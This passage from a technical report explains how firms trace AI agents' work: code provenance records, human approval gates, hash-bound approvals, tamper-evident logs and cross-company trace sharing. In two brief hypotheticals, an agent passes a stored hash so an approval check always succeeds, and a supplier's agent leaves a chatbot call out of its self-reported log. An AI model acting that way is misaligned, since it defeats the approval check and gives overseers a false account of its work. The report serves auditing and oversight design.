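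The remaining 18 percent of tickets had no linked change. The rule required every change to name a ticket, but it did not require every ticket to lead to a change. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the unlinked tickets and found that about half described faults that some other change seemed to have fixed. Another 18 percent of the 50 had led to changes outside the code, such as a correction to instructions on a wiki, and 10 percent were questions or announcements. A missing link can therefore mean that someone forgot to write it, that the work happened outside the system, or that there was nothing to link. The unlinked tickets in the open-source projects probably include some of each kind, so the low shares of linked tickets there overstate how often developers forgot.

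People can also fill in a compulsory field incorrectly. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a developer could name the wrong ticket. If the manufacturer's approval page required a reference, a manager in a hurry could enter any number that the page accepted.

### Connecting AI-written code to the conversation behind it

When an AI agent writes code, the program running it can record which conversation the agent was in, which files it changed and when, so linking the code to the conversation doesn't depend on a developer's memory. Several projects from 2026 try to preserve this information.

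Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification from the company behind an AI coding tool. Its basic unit is a "trace record", which describes where some lines of code came from and has no connection with the spans and traces of distributed tracing. One record might show that lines 42 to 67 of a file came from an AI, name the model, identify the version of the code and give the address of the conversation in which the agent wrote them. To find the origin of a line, a developer goes through three steps:

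1. A standard command, usually named "blame", finds the commit that last changed the line.
2. The developer looks up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. The record gives the range that contains the line and, if there is one, the address of the conversation.

The address is optional. The specification's example of a minimal valid record shows only that an AI contributed lines 1 to 50 of a file. It doesn't include which model wrote the lines or what the developer had asked for. MCP's trace context fields have the same weakness because they are also optional.

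The first step can also fail. Developers often rewrite a series of commits to tidy it up, which is called rebasing. Git, the most widely used system for storing code, then gives the rewritten commits new identifiers, so a record that names an old commit no longer matches. Cursor's specification leaves it to each tool to deal with rebases and merges, but suggests two partial remedies. One is to use Jujutsu, a newer system that keeps a stable identifier for a change when someone rebases it. The other is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the lines, which lets software find the lines after someone moves them, provided nobody has edited any of them.

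Agent Trace also leaves open where to keep the records. It is still a draft, and its version number, 0.1.0, doesn't fit the pattern in its own schema, which allows only two numbers. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks placed it in the "Assess" category of its technology survey. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams and notes that the blame command doesn't show whether a human or an AI changed a line. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* gives a working example and reports that people still look up the conversation behind a piece of code by hand.

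Other projects store more of the conversation alongside the code. agentdiff, an open-source tool, writes a signed record for each commit, listing the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a single format that records who produced which code, along with the whole session, so that people can replay how the agent arrived at the code. A developer's note, also titled *Agent Trace* (2026), describes a simpler arrangement in which the agent attaches a transcript of each session to the changes it proposes.

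These tools connect the code to the conversation with the agent, but the reason for the change may come from earlier, such as a customer's complaint or a decision in a meeting. *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, proposes a separate record of the specifications, reviews and decisions that came before the code. Agent Trace would then link to that record through a field for related resources. The field can hold the address of any record, including a ticket or a meeting transcript, but a person or a program has to know which address to enter. If the customer complained to the developer by phone, a person again has to make the connection.

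### What recording does to people

One response to these gaps is to record more, by transcribing every call, keeping every chat and requiring a link for every decision. Recording what software does would mostly take storage and computing time, but people notice that they are being recorded and may change what they do.

Ethan Bernstein studied such a change in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), at a very large mobile phone factory in China. He first placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers. They learned that their colleagues had worked out faster ways of doing the job, but went back to the official method when managers were watching, because explaining an improvement took effort and could cause trouble. Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines, so that workers could see one another but managers could not easily see in. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent.

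The concealment matters as much as the output to anyone trying to reconstruct work. A manager who watched the lines saw the official method, so a record based on those observations would have been detailed and wrong. Once the lines were curtained off, the factory could no longer see how the work was done, but it still counted the phones produced. The experiment concerned physical work at one factory, and being watched by a manager differs from having a program save a reference to an email. But a manager who knows that the firm will keep a transcript might also describe a decision in terms of the official procedure.

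A 2023 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved workers' performance, and it found slightly more stress among those monitored. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when the employer was open about it and when it was less invasive. Most of this research concerns monitoring meant to measure how well people work. A firm that records links only to explain decisions has a different purpose, but its employees have to trust it to keep to that, since the same records would also show who answers slowly.

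Chappidi and colleagues (2025) studied record-keeping whose stated purpose is accountability for automated systems, which is closer to the case here. According to the summary in Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the study found that such record-keeping can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Resistance could make the record worse. If the engineer and the manager move sensitive discussions from the transcribed call to a private phone call, the transcript will contain only the uncontroversial part, and an investigator might mistake that part for the whole discussion.

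### A reference without the content

A firm can record that a decision relied on a message without copying the message. The record for the manufacturer's order might contain the order number, the Message-ID of the supplier's reply, the identifier of the call and the time of the approval. The email would stay in the mailbox and any transcript in the meeting software. People could open them only if something went wrong and they had permission. Under Cursor's specification, a record can similarly give the address of a conversation, whereas agentdiff copies part of the prompt into the record.

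This answers much of the objection to recording everything, because the manager does not have to expose the whole conversation to everyone who can see the order. The approach is compatible with Shi and DiFranzo's recommendation that developers, auditors, users and other affected people should get different views of an AI agent's recorded action, all linked to the same action identifier. An auditor might need to see the policy and the permissions, while someone whose booking an agent cancelled might need to see only the action, the responsible organisation and how to get the cancellation corrected.

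But a list of references still shows who talked to whom, how often and how quickly. An employer could use it to rank staff without reading their messages. In a small team, the fact that the manager called the company's lawyer just before rejecting an order may be as sensitive as what the two discussed. Limiting who can search the references, and for what purpose, is therefore as necessary as restricting access to the content.

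The content also has to remain available. The 40 commits that pointed to Apache's old tracker had correct references, but these were useless once the tracker's data was gone. If the manufacturer deletes meeting transcripts after 30 days, the reference will prove that a call took place but not show why the engineer accepted the part. Keeping transcripts longer when a call led to an order would help, though it would also bring back some of the surveillance that the bare reference was supposed to avoid.

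Someone must still choose the references. Software can collect the Message-ID of an email that the agent read, but only the manager knows that a remark in the corridor settled the matter. A short written reason, entered when the manager accepts the substitute, would preserve the remark without anyone having to record conversations. It would be the manager's own account, though, and might leave things out.

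## Human approvals that pause and restart an agent

An approval gate gives the manager an obvious place to enter such a reason, because the agent cannot place the order until the manager opens a page and makes a choice. The choice and the order both pass through the manufacturer's own software, so the manufacturer could record the whole handoff. But the manufacturer can still lose the connection between the choice and the order, because the process (the running copy of the program) that proposed the order has often stopped by the time the manager decides.

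### From the proposal to the order

LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describe similar ways of pausing. For the manufacturer's agent, with invented times, the pause would go like this:

1. At 16:00 on Monday, the agent's language model asks to use a tool called `place_order`. The developer has marked this tool as needing approval, so the software does not run it.
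2. The software saves the agent's state, including the proposed order, in a database. The process can then stop.
3. The manufacturer's own code emails the manager a link to the approval page.
4. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the manager opens the page and clicks "approve". The browser sends this choice to the server as a new web request.
5. A new process loads the saved state, adds the manager's answer and places the order.

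The trace context is lost between the second step and the fifth. On Monday it was in the memory of a process that has since stopped, and the email to the manager did not include it. The browser's request on Tuesday doesn't carry it either, so the server starts a new trace. The new process finds the saved state through a different identifier, which LangGraph calls `thread_id`, so the agent resumes with its whole conversation but under the new trace.

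Frameworks differ on whether an agent's work before and after an approval counts as one run or two. OpenAI treats the resumed work as the same run, however long the wait. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a protocol between agents and the applications people use, in which the paused run ends and the person's answer starts a new one. Neither choice determines the number of traces, because the tracing software has its own rules.

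When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it restarts the whole node (the step of the agent's program that contains the pause) from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. LangChain warns that this can create duplicate records. It can also mislead someone reading the trace, who may see a second stock check on Tuesday and conclude that the agent did the job twice. If the node calls a language model to draft the order before the pause, the second draft may differ from the one the manager saw.

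An agent's model, instructions or tools may change while it waits for approval, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises developers to store a version marker with any approval that may take a while. An investigator would also need that marker to tell whether the agent changed before the run resumed.

### Three ways to connect the two halves

A developer could record an approval as a span that opens when the agent asks and closes when the person answers. This method suits approvals that take seconds, such as those of a programmer watching a coding agent. For the manager's approval, the process would have to keep running all night, because a program sends a span to the store only when the span finishes. If a software update restarted the process at midnight, the approval span would be lost and Tuesday's order would point to a missing parent.

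Saving the trace context with the agent's state avoids that problem. Tuesday's process reads the saved identifiers and opens a span in Monday's trace, with Monday's proposal as its parent. This works even though the parent finished hours earlier.

*Traces across crashes and resumes*, from the documentation for the workflow system Flyte, describes this method for runs that crash and restart. Each new process would normally generate its own trace identifier. Flyte's tracing plugin instead reads the trace context from values that Flyte stores with the task's inputs. If no context came from outside, the plugin calculates the trace identifier from the names of the organisation, project, domain and run, so every process gets the same identifier without contacting the others. Span identifiers are still random, so the attempts before and after the crash appear as separate branches of one trace.

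Flyte also reuses the results of completed steps instead of repeating them, and the plugin marks their spans `flyte.replayed=true`. A similar mark at an approval gate would show which of the steps recorded on Tuesday ran that day. However, the task's own code can overwrite the stored context by using the same name for another value.

Saving the trace context does not guarantee that a resumed run will restore it. OpenAI's toolkit saves trace metadata in the run's state, but the `reattach_resumed_trace` setting in OpenAI's *Tracing module* is off unless other code turns it on. The saved state also omits the credentials for exporting traces unless the developer asks for them, so a resumed run could send its spans to a different account. A developer can check for both problems by pausing a test run, resuming it in a new process and comparing the trace identifiers.

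The remaining method is to start a new trace on Tuesday and link its first span to Monday's proposal, which requires the same saved identifiers. Links are useful even to a firm that restores the context, because the order has two immediate causes, the agent's proposal and the manager's click, but its span can have only one parent.

| | One open span | Restored context | New trace with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
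| Timeouts | A restart or time limit during the wait destroys the span | Analysis software may treat the trace as complete before the manager answers | Each trace ends normally |
| Sampling | One decision normally covers the whole order | The saved flag repeats Monday's decision, but software that selects traces afterwards may already have discarded Monday's spans | The store may keep one trace and discard the other |
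| Retention | Monday's finished spans may expire before the rest | Monday's spans may expire first, leaving Tuesday's with a missing parent | Monday's trace may expire first, leaving a link to nothing |
| Display | One bar that lasts 18 hours | One trace that consists almost entirely of waiting | Two traces, which many viewers open separately |

If an agent works for ten seconds in total and waits 18 hours for approval, its work takes up about 0.015 percent of the timeline, which is less than a pixel on an ordinary screen. Long gaps can also split a trace for automatic analysis, as they do at Meta.

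The link goes only from Tuesday's span to Monday's. Monday's span contains nothing about Tuesday, so an investigator who starts from the draft may not find the order. Writing the same approval number on both spans would let them search from either one. For overnight approvals, using both a link and a shared approval number is probably safest, provided the store keeps both traces.

### What an approval record should contain

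Even perfectly connected traces show only that a click came before an order. To find out what the manager agreed to, an investigator needs a record of the decision itself. The frameworks supply only parts of that record, and the developer has to add the rest. In Strands Agents, the object that represents a pause has an identifier, a name, a reason for pausing and the person's response, but no field for who responded or when. OpenAI's toolkit gives the application the names of the agent and the tool, and the details of the proposed call.

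A useful record for the manufacturer's order might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The manager's account, their role and how they logged in |
| What they were shown | A saved copy of the approval page, including any warnings |
| Action approved | Order 7731: 200 of part P-4471 at €1.80 each |
| Edits | None |
| Time | Page opened at 09:58 on Tuesday; approved at 10:00 |
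| Action executed | Order 7731: 200 of part P-4471-S at €1.80 each |
| References | Approval number, the identifiers of both spans and the agent's version |

The edits need their own field because LangGraph lets a person change a proposed action before the agent continues. If the record keeps only the final version, a quantity the manager corrected will look like the agent's choice.

The record should also state which tool calls the approval covers. OpenAI's toolkit normally ties an approval to the identifier of a single tool call. A developer can instead set `always_approve`, which applies the same answer to every later call to that tool for the rest of the run. The manager could click once and approve three more orders that they never saw. Code can also answer some approval requests without a person, and a record that attributed such an answer to a person would be false.

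Some firms handle approvals in a separate system, such as a purchasing program. In that case, LangChain advises developers to treat the signal that resumes the agent only as a sign that the operator has returned, and to have the agent look up the decision in the purchasing program. Even after an approval, the user still needs permission to use the underlying tool, according to the documentation of TrueFoundry, which sells software for running agents.

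### No standard field for the decision

A firm that wants to include this information in its traces has to choose its own field names. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for common operations and attributes, including some for AI agents. In April 2026, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined spans for creating and invoking an agent, and referred readers to a companion page for tool calls. It listed eight operations, including `chat`, `execute_tool` and `retrieval`, but none for approval. Its attributes covered the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the amount of text processed, but not an approval, the person who gave it or what they decided.

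The text therefore supports a 2026 commentary by TinyFish, which found that the conventions have no attribute for a human approval decision and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. According to TinyFish, this is because the conventions suit a developer looking for faults, whereas an auditor needs to know who allowed the agent to act.

Version 1.41 of the conventions has since added a span for workflows (Greptime, 2026). According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), version 1.42.0 moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August the repository still had "Development" status and no official release. Wang's overview of the repository includes planning steps and evaluation results, but no approval field. Nick-heo-eg had proposed attributes for recording decisions made before an action, with an example in which software refers a question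 of cost to a person. In January 2026, the proposal was waiting for the maintainers' approval.

In the meantime, the existing attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id` can help. It identifies the conversation or thread an operation belongs to. If the manufacturer recorded LangGraph's `thread_id` there on both days, a search for that value would find both traces, even if nobody had saved the trace context. The attribute would not show what the manager approved.

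### Approving one part and ordering another

The last two entries in the sample record, P-4471 and P-4471-S, differ because the part approved in the wrong-part story was not the part ordered. The approval page showed the agent's draft order for P-4471, written before the supplier replied. After the approval, the agent read the reply and ordered the substitute, P-4471-S. The manager had already accepted the substitute on the call with the engineer, so nobody was surprised by the order or noticed that the approval was for a different part.

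Software can catch this by calculating a hash of each order's content. The same content always gives the same hash, while changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. The approval page would calculate and store a hash of the order it showed to the manager. Just before the order went out, the purchasing program would calculate a hash of the order it was about to send:

```
Approved: {"order":7731,"part":"P-4471","price":"1.80","quantity":200}
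Hash:     4be1...90c7

To send:  {"order":7731,"part":"P-4471-S","price":"1.80","quantity":200}
Hash:     d27a...1f35
```

The hashes above are invented and shortened. Because they differ, the purchasing program would hold the order and ask the manager to approve the new version. The mismatch means that the recorded approval does not cover this order. It does not mean that anyone did anything wrong, since the manager wanted the substitute. If the manufacturer compared the hashes only during an investigation, it would find the mismatch after the part had arrived.

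A hash does not show what changed, so the manufacturer has to keep the approved order as well. The two programs must also write orders in exactly the same way. If one puts the quantity before the part number, or writes 200 as 200.0, the hashes will differ even though the orders are the same. The hash covers only the fields included in the order. The order in the example has no delivery address, so someone could change the address without affecting the hash.

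The comparison must use the order that is about to go out. If the agent passed the stored hash to the purchasing program and the program accepted it, the check would succeed whatever the agent ordered.

LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, because they may have changed. If this check showed that the price had risen to €1.85 overnight, the corrected order would no longer match the approval. The manufacturer could ask the manager again, or let the manager approve a limit, such as 200 of P-4471 at no more than €2 each. The purchasing program would then check whether the order fell within the limit instead of requiring an identical hash.

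### Binding the approval to the action

A protocol from the company ChainIT builds this kind of check into payments. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance director who wants to send $60,000 to a supplier. Company rules require another approver for anything above $25,000. The software writes the payment in a fixed format, calculates its hash and reserves the money for it. Both people approve the same hash. After checking the rules again, the software issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes. The program that sends the payment rebuilds the hash from its own instructions and compares it with the approved one.

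If someone changed the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the hash would change, and both people would have to approve the new payment. The hash also covers a nonce, a value that differs for every payment, so an old approval cannot match a second payment for the same amount. An approval for a batch of payments counts only if it covers each payment individually. The paper describes the company's own design and reports no trial of it.

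The manager reads the order on a screen, because nobody can read an order from its hash, and has to trust that the software hashed the same order. Blackburn and colleagues nevertheless write that the approver approves "a digest, not a screen" (a digest is a hash). If a faulty page displayed P-4471 but hashed an order for P-4471-S, every later check would succeed, and the record would make it look as if the manager had chosen the substitute. A saved copy of the page would reveal the fault.

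Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, concentrates on protecting the record from later changes. KYA is an open-source system that keeps a log of what each agent did. The log has seven types of entry, including one for human decisions, `hil_decision`, and one for tool calls, which stores the exact details of the attempted call. KYA gives each entry a code:

*h*ᵢ = H_K(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code of the entry before it, ‖ joins the two, and H_K is a hash that requires a secret key K. Each code therefore depends on everything earlier in the chain. If someone changed the manager's "reject" to "approve" without the key, the codes would no longer match.

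Anyone who has the key can check the chain, but they can also write a false one. In KYA's first version, the firm that runs the agents holds the key, so the log is weak evidence in a dispute with that firm. Quadri leaves a version requiring several parties to sign together for future work. The chain also preserves entries without adding missing detail, so if the manager's entry contains only "approved", the chain won't show which part that referred to.

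KYA keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent. When it receives OpenTelemetry spans, it uses a temporary list to match trace identifiers to runs. If an entry on that list expires while the agent waits overnight for the manager's approval, Tuesday's order could end up in a different chain from Monday's proposal, even if the developer restored the trace context correctly.

### What a click proves

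Suppose the manufacturer fixes all of this, and the manager approves the order for P-4471-S shown on the page. The hashes match, but the part still does not fit. The login shows which account sent the approval, and the hash shows which order was approved. A fingerprint or face check, which Blackburn and colleagues require for an agent's riskier payments, makes it more likely that the manager was the person at the computer. None of this shows that the manager knew the substitute had a different thread.

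Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their protocol does not remove risks such as deception of an authorised person about an invoice, coercion, or collusion between people who satisfy all the formal rules, and in each case the approval would be technically valid.

The copy of the page is often the best evidence of what the manager could have understood. If the page contained only the supplier's phrase "direct replacement", the manager could not have learned about the thread from it. If it showed both thread sizes side by side with a warning, an investigator would have more reason to ask why the manager went ahead. The manager might still have missed the warning or had a reason for ignoring it.

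Timing gives weaker evidence. Someone who approves 60 orders in ten minutes probably does not read them carefully. A page that stays open for half an hour proves little, because the manager may have been at lunch. Having the manager type the thread size before approving would show that they had found it, but not that they had compared it with the old part. It would also slow down every order, so the manufacturer might require it only for parts that are expensive to replace.

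## Work that enters another firm's systems

After the manager approves the order, the agent sends it over the internet to the supplier's ordering system. The manufacturer controls every program up to that point, but not how the supplier records what arrives. In the wrong-part story, fragment C ends with this request. Fragment D begins in the supplier's store, under a trace identifier that the manufacturer has never seen.

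Someone can join the two fragments from their identifiers only if the manufacturer's identifier reaches the supplier, the supplier saves it with records that it keeps, and that person has permission to read both firms' records. If the supplier discards the identifier, a manufacturer with access to the supplier's records would find thousands of orders and no identifier to match the right one. If the supplier saves the identifier but refuses access, the manufacturer knows only that a matching record may exist.

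Current standards deal mainly with passing the trace identifier to the other firm's systems. The charter of W3C's tracing group also includes in its mission a common format for sharing whole traces or fragments between tools. But the only two specifications it commits the group to deliver, Trace Context Level 2 and the baggage format, concern what travels with a request. Two firms that use OpenTelemetry could already exchange spans in its export format, so lack of permission is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of a standard format.

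### Why a public service starts a new trace

A supplier that continued every incoming trace would let strangers interfere with its monitoring. W3C warns that an attacker could set the sampling flag on every request, which could overload the service with recording work or run up its trace storage bill. The attacker could also give many unrelated requests the same trace identifier, so that the supplier's software combined them into one meaningless trace. OpenTelemetry adds that a forged header might exploit a fault in the code that reads it.

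A careless customer can also disrupt a supplier's traces. Thwaites (2023) points out in *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* that W3C's standard doesn't define how far a trace should travel. If a customer's software sends its trace headers by accident, the supplier's system adopts the customer's trace identifiers and baggage. The supplier's traces may then have no root, because the root span is in the customer's store. An engineer at the supplier could easily mistake the missing root for a lost record.

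Sharing a trace also carries a privacy risk, even though the identifiers are random and W3C forbids personal information in the tracing headers. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks for a price through an anonymous marketplace, then orders from the manufacturer's own account as part of the same trace. The supplier could use the trace identifier to work out who had asked for the price. W3C calls the privacy risks of `traceparent` "theoretical rather than practical". It lets services restart a trace to remove these risks, but asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. In a privacy review, Doty noted that the specification played down some risks and left some remedies unspecified or discouraged them.

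The sender may also want to remove the headers. OpenTelemetry warns that internal identifiers and baggage can reveal how a firm's systems or business work. A draft from the IETF (2024), which develops internet standards, warns that outsiders could use trace headers to infer the layout of a managed network.

A service can start a new trace and still link it to the caller's trace. OpenTelemetry describes using span links this way when a service's policy is not to trust incoming context. The supplier's ordering system would generate a new trace identifier, open a root span and save the manufacturer's identifiers in a link on that span. Calls to the supplier's other programs would then carry only the new identifier.

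| | Continue the caller's trace | New trace with a link | New trace without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier on the supplier's spans | The manufacturer's | The supplier's own | The supplier's own |
| Where the supplier saves the manufacturer's identifier | On every span | In one link | Nowhere |
| What a forged header can do | Mix unrelated records in one trace | Create a false link | Nothing |
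| How to find the order from the manufacturer's identifier | Search by trace identifier | Search the links | Not possible; correlation is needed |

For orders from strangers, the link is the best compromise, provided the supplier's store lets people search by link. But the manufacturer's records don't show the supplier's new identifier, so the manufacturer has to ask the supplier to search. The supplier could avoid this by returning its identifier with the order confirmation. According to W3C's charter, the second level of Trace Context is intended to include a way to carry context in responses.

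The case for restarting the trace is weaker when the caller is a known customer. W3C suggests treating requests from logged-in callers differently from anonymous ones. The supplier knows who the manufacturer is and can complain or close its account if it misuses the headers, so the supplier could reasonably continue the manufacturer's traces.

AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* lists generating a new trace identifier at each agent boundary as a mistake, because it breaks the chain. This advice for multi-agent systems seems to conflict with the advice to restart, but AWS also recommends sending a correlation ID, which works with restarts. The application creates this separate identifier and passes it on at every step. The tracing software does not use it to group spans, so it survives when a receiver starts a new trace. The manufacturer and the supplier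 could use order number 7731 this way if both recorded it on their spans.

### When only one half survives

Even if the supplier receives and saves the identifier, one firm may have discarded its part of the trace. If each firm independently keeps a random 10 percent of its traces, the chance that both keep their traces for a given order is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the chatbot company also kept an independent 10 percent, all three would have traces for only about one order in a thousand.

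The table compares this with other arrangements, for 10,000 orders.

| Arrangement | Both halves kept | One half kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm independently keeps 10% | 100 | 1,800 | 8,100 |
| The manufacturer keeps 10% and the supplier follows its flag | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Both choose by trace identifier; the manufacturer keeps 10%, the supplier 2% | 200 | 800 | 9,000 |
| The manufacturer keeps everything, the supplier 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

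The second arrangement uses the sampling flag as W3C suggests. The supplier has to pay for storage that mainly benefits its customer and trust the customer not to flag everything.

In the third arrangement, both firms treat the random part of the trace identifier as a number and keep the trace if the number is low enough. The supplier's 2 percent then falls entirely within the manufacturer's 10 percent. The second level of Trace Context supports this method with a flag that marks identifiers as random. If the supplier restarts traces, it has to apply the rule to the manufacturer's identifier before replacing it.

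Some firms decide which traces to keep only after a request has finished, based on how long it took or whether it failed. Such a rule might well discard the trace of the order for the wrong part, because the supplier's system booked the order quickly and without an error. AWS recommends keeping all traces of security-critical operations and a sample of routine ones. The manufacturer might count every purchase by an agent as critical, while the supplier treats the same orders as routine.

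Records that survive sampling are still deleted when their retention period ends. Suppose the manufacturer keeps traces for 90 days, the supplier for 30 and the chatbot company for 14. The part arrives a week after the order, and ten days later an engineer finds that it doesn't fit. That is 17 days after the order, so the chatbot company has deleted its record, though the manufacturer and supplier still have theirs. AWS advises firms to match retention to their needs for investigation and compliance, but the chatbot company will normally consider its own needs rather than those of its customer's customer.

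The firms' clocks may also disagree. This doesn't damage the tree, which depends on identifiers, but an investigator may need to know the order of events that no pointer connects, such as whether the supplier corrected its parts catalogue before or after it booked the order. A joined request can help to correct the times. Suppose the manufacturer's span shows that it sent the order at 10:00:05 and received confirmation at 10:00:07, while the supplier's span runs from 10:00:45 to 10:00:46. The supplier must have handled the order after the manufacturer sent it and before the confirmation arrived, so the supplier's clock was 39 to 40 seconds ahead of the manufacturer's. The investigator can then adjust the supplier's other times from that morning, as long as the same clock produced them.

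### Trace context between agents

In the sale so far, a person at the supplier pastes an email into a chatbot. If the supplier replaced that person with a sales agent, the two firms' agents could communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for requests between agents. One agent reads the other's "agent card", which gives its address and abilities, then sends it a message. The receiving agent can open a task with an identifier that both sides use to follow the work.

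A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that agents take part in distributed tracing using the existing web standard, which carries the trace context in HTTP headers such as `traceparent`. MCP instead reserves fields for the trace context inside the message. The A2A document also recommends logging the task identifier and any correlation IDs with the trace context. These are recommendations, so an agent can comply with the A2A protocol without following them.

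The task identifier is useful if the supplier restarts the trace, because both firms have it anyway. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) advises developers to record it on their spans from the start, along with the context identifier that groups related tasks. Ghumare says builders complain about gaps in tracing, because one request can pass from an A2A agent through a gateway to several MCP servers, and each layer has its own tracing.

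A firm that relies on task identifiers has to keep the tasks themselves. The protocol's Python library stores them only in memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the developer has connected a database. A2A messages also don't identify the user or the client, whose identities the firms establish through the web login. If the supplier saved the messages but not the login details, it might have the full text of a request but no record of who sent it.

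The manufacturer also can't see from the trace context what the supplier's agent did. This is deliberate. Under the A2A Protocol's principle of "opaque execution", agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

An optional extension lets an agent reveal more. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe a traceability extension that adds a `ResponseTrace`, a log of the steps an agent took. Each step is a call either to a tool or to another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear inside those of the first. A simplified log from the supplier's sales agent might look like this:

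```
ResponseTrace: supplier's sales agent
  ToolInvocation:  check stock of P-4471
  AgentInvocation: ask the chatbot for a substitute
    ToolInvocation: search the parts catalogue
```

With this log, the manufacturer would learn that the substitute came from a chatbot, which none of its records show. It would not need access to the supplier's store, because the supplier's agent would send the information. But the log is the supplier's own account, and if the agent left out the call to the chatbot, the manufacturer would see a shorter log and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

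Aion publishes a different extension with almost the same name, "Traceability". It sends W3C's headers and baggage to the receiving agent, which must not return any trace data. The two firms are supposed to match their records in a shared store instead. A firm that asks whether a supplier's agent "supports traceability" therefore needs to find out which extension the supplier means.

Examples of A2A tracing often show one continuous trace across both agents, which can make the problem look solved. In *Tracing Remote Agents*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, the calling agent adds a `traceparent` header, the remote agent continues the trace, and the spans of both appear in a single tree. But both programs send their spans to the same address on the developer's own computer. According to the documentation, if the two sides use different stores, someone can search each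 one for the shared trace identifier.

Within one firm, that extra search is a small inconvenience. Between the manufacturer and the supplier, there may be no one with permission to run both searches, and the supplier's search finds nothing if the supplier restarted the trace without keeping a link to the old one. The example shows that the identifier can pass between two agents, but it relies on a shared store where two firms would need an agreement.

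Ghumare advises agents to check that a caller is allowed to see a task, even if the caller has the right task identifier. An agent should also give the same answer for a task that does not exist as for one the caller is not allowed to see, because different answers would let strangers discover which identifiers are real. This is sensible security, but it leaves an investigator unable to tell whether the supplier deleted the record, is withholding it or never had it.

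### The broken attribution chain

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the research organisation Gradient Institute, treats these gaps as a problem of governance. It distinguishes systems by how much governance the agents' owners share. One organisation may control every agent, several may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that controls every agent can inspect and change the whole system, but it loses that power once other organisations' agents are involved.

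Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for a failure to establish who was responsible for an outcome, which they say results from opacity between organisations. In the wrong-part story, the manufacturer can attribute the order to its agent and the approval to its manager, but it can't follow the choice of part back through the supplier to the chatbot.

They propose three controls: shared identity, a trusted log, and records signed by each participant. For the two firms, these might work as follows:

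- With a shared system of identity, both firms would use the same name for the supplier's sales agent. At present the manufacturer might know it by a web address, while the supplier's own records use an internal account name.
- A log that both firms trusted would hold an entry for each handoff, so that neither could quietly remove one afterwards. The firms would have to agree on who ran the log and what went into it.
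- If each firm signed its own records, the supplier could not later deny having written the offer, and anyone could detect a change to it.

These controls would make existing records easier to connect and harder to dispute. Like KYA's log, they would not add missing detail, so a signed entry containing only "offered P-4471-S" would prove who made the offer but not why. A trusted log would also lack any handoff that neither firm entered.

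The controls depend on cooperation before anything goes wrong, and Reid and colleagues do not examine cases where people break the rules they agreed to, such as a supplier deleting records it had promised to keep. Their analysis also focuses on requests between agents, so it is less useful when a salesperson copies text from an email into a chatbot.

### Why firms withhold records, and what they could agree

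Firms have good reasons to keep their traces private, including protecting trade secrets. The manufacturer's trace might show that its agent would have paid €2 for a part that the supplier offered at €1.80, which would help the supplier in the next negotiation. The supplier's trace might reveal its profit margin or the instructions it gives its sales agent. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents the opacity of A2A agents as a benefit because it helps protect intellectual property and private data.

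Liability gives the supplier another reason to withhold its records. They might show that nobody checked the thread size before the salesperson offered the substitute. If the manufacturer asked for compensation, those records could decide the dispute, and a cautious lawyer might advise the supplier to disclose nothing until it had to. The same concern could lead a firm to record less.

Customer data is harder to bargain over, because it concerns people and firms outside the dispute. The salesperson may have asked the chatbot about several customers in one conversation, so the chatbot company can't simply hand over all of it when one customer's supplier has a problem with an order.

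These reasons count against giving the other firm free access to a store. They count much less against keeping records and disclosing a limited part when something goes wrong. Each firm could keep its own segment of the trace, save the other's reference with it, and agree in the purchasing contract when it has to disclose the segment. The terms might look like this:

| Term | What the manufacturer and the supplier might agree |
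|---|---|
| Records | Each keeps the spans for every order placed by an agent, with the order number and the other firm's trace identifier |
| Retention | 180 days, or until a dispute ends |
| Reason for a request | A part does not fit or differs from the one the manager approved |
| Disclosure | The steps that led to the offer, with times and the people or systems involved |
| Exclusions | Profit margins, negotiating limits and other customers' data |
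| Reader | An engineer from the other firm, or an independent expert if either firm objects |

This would deal with the sampling and retention problems as well as permission, because a firm can't disclose a trace it didn't keep. It would also cost less than a shared store, since most orders cause no dispute and nobody would need to read their traces.

The supplier would still choose what to hand over, and might use the exclusions to hide an embarrassing step. An independent expert could check the selection against the full record. Entries signed at the time of the work would help show whether the supplier had changed the record since, but the expert might still miss a step the supplier never recorded.

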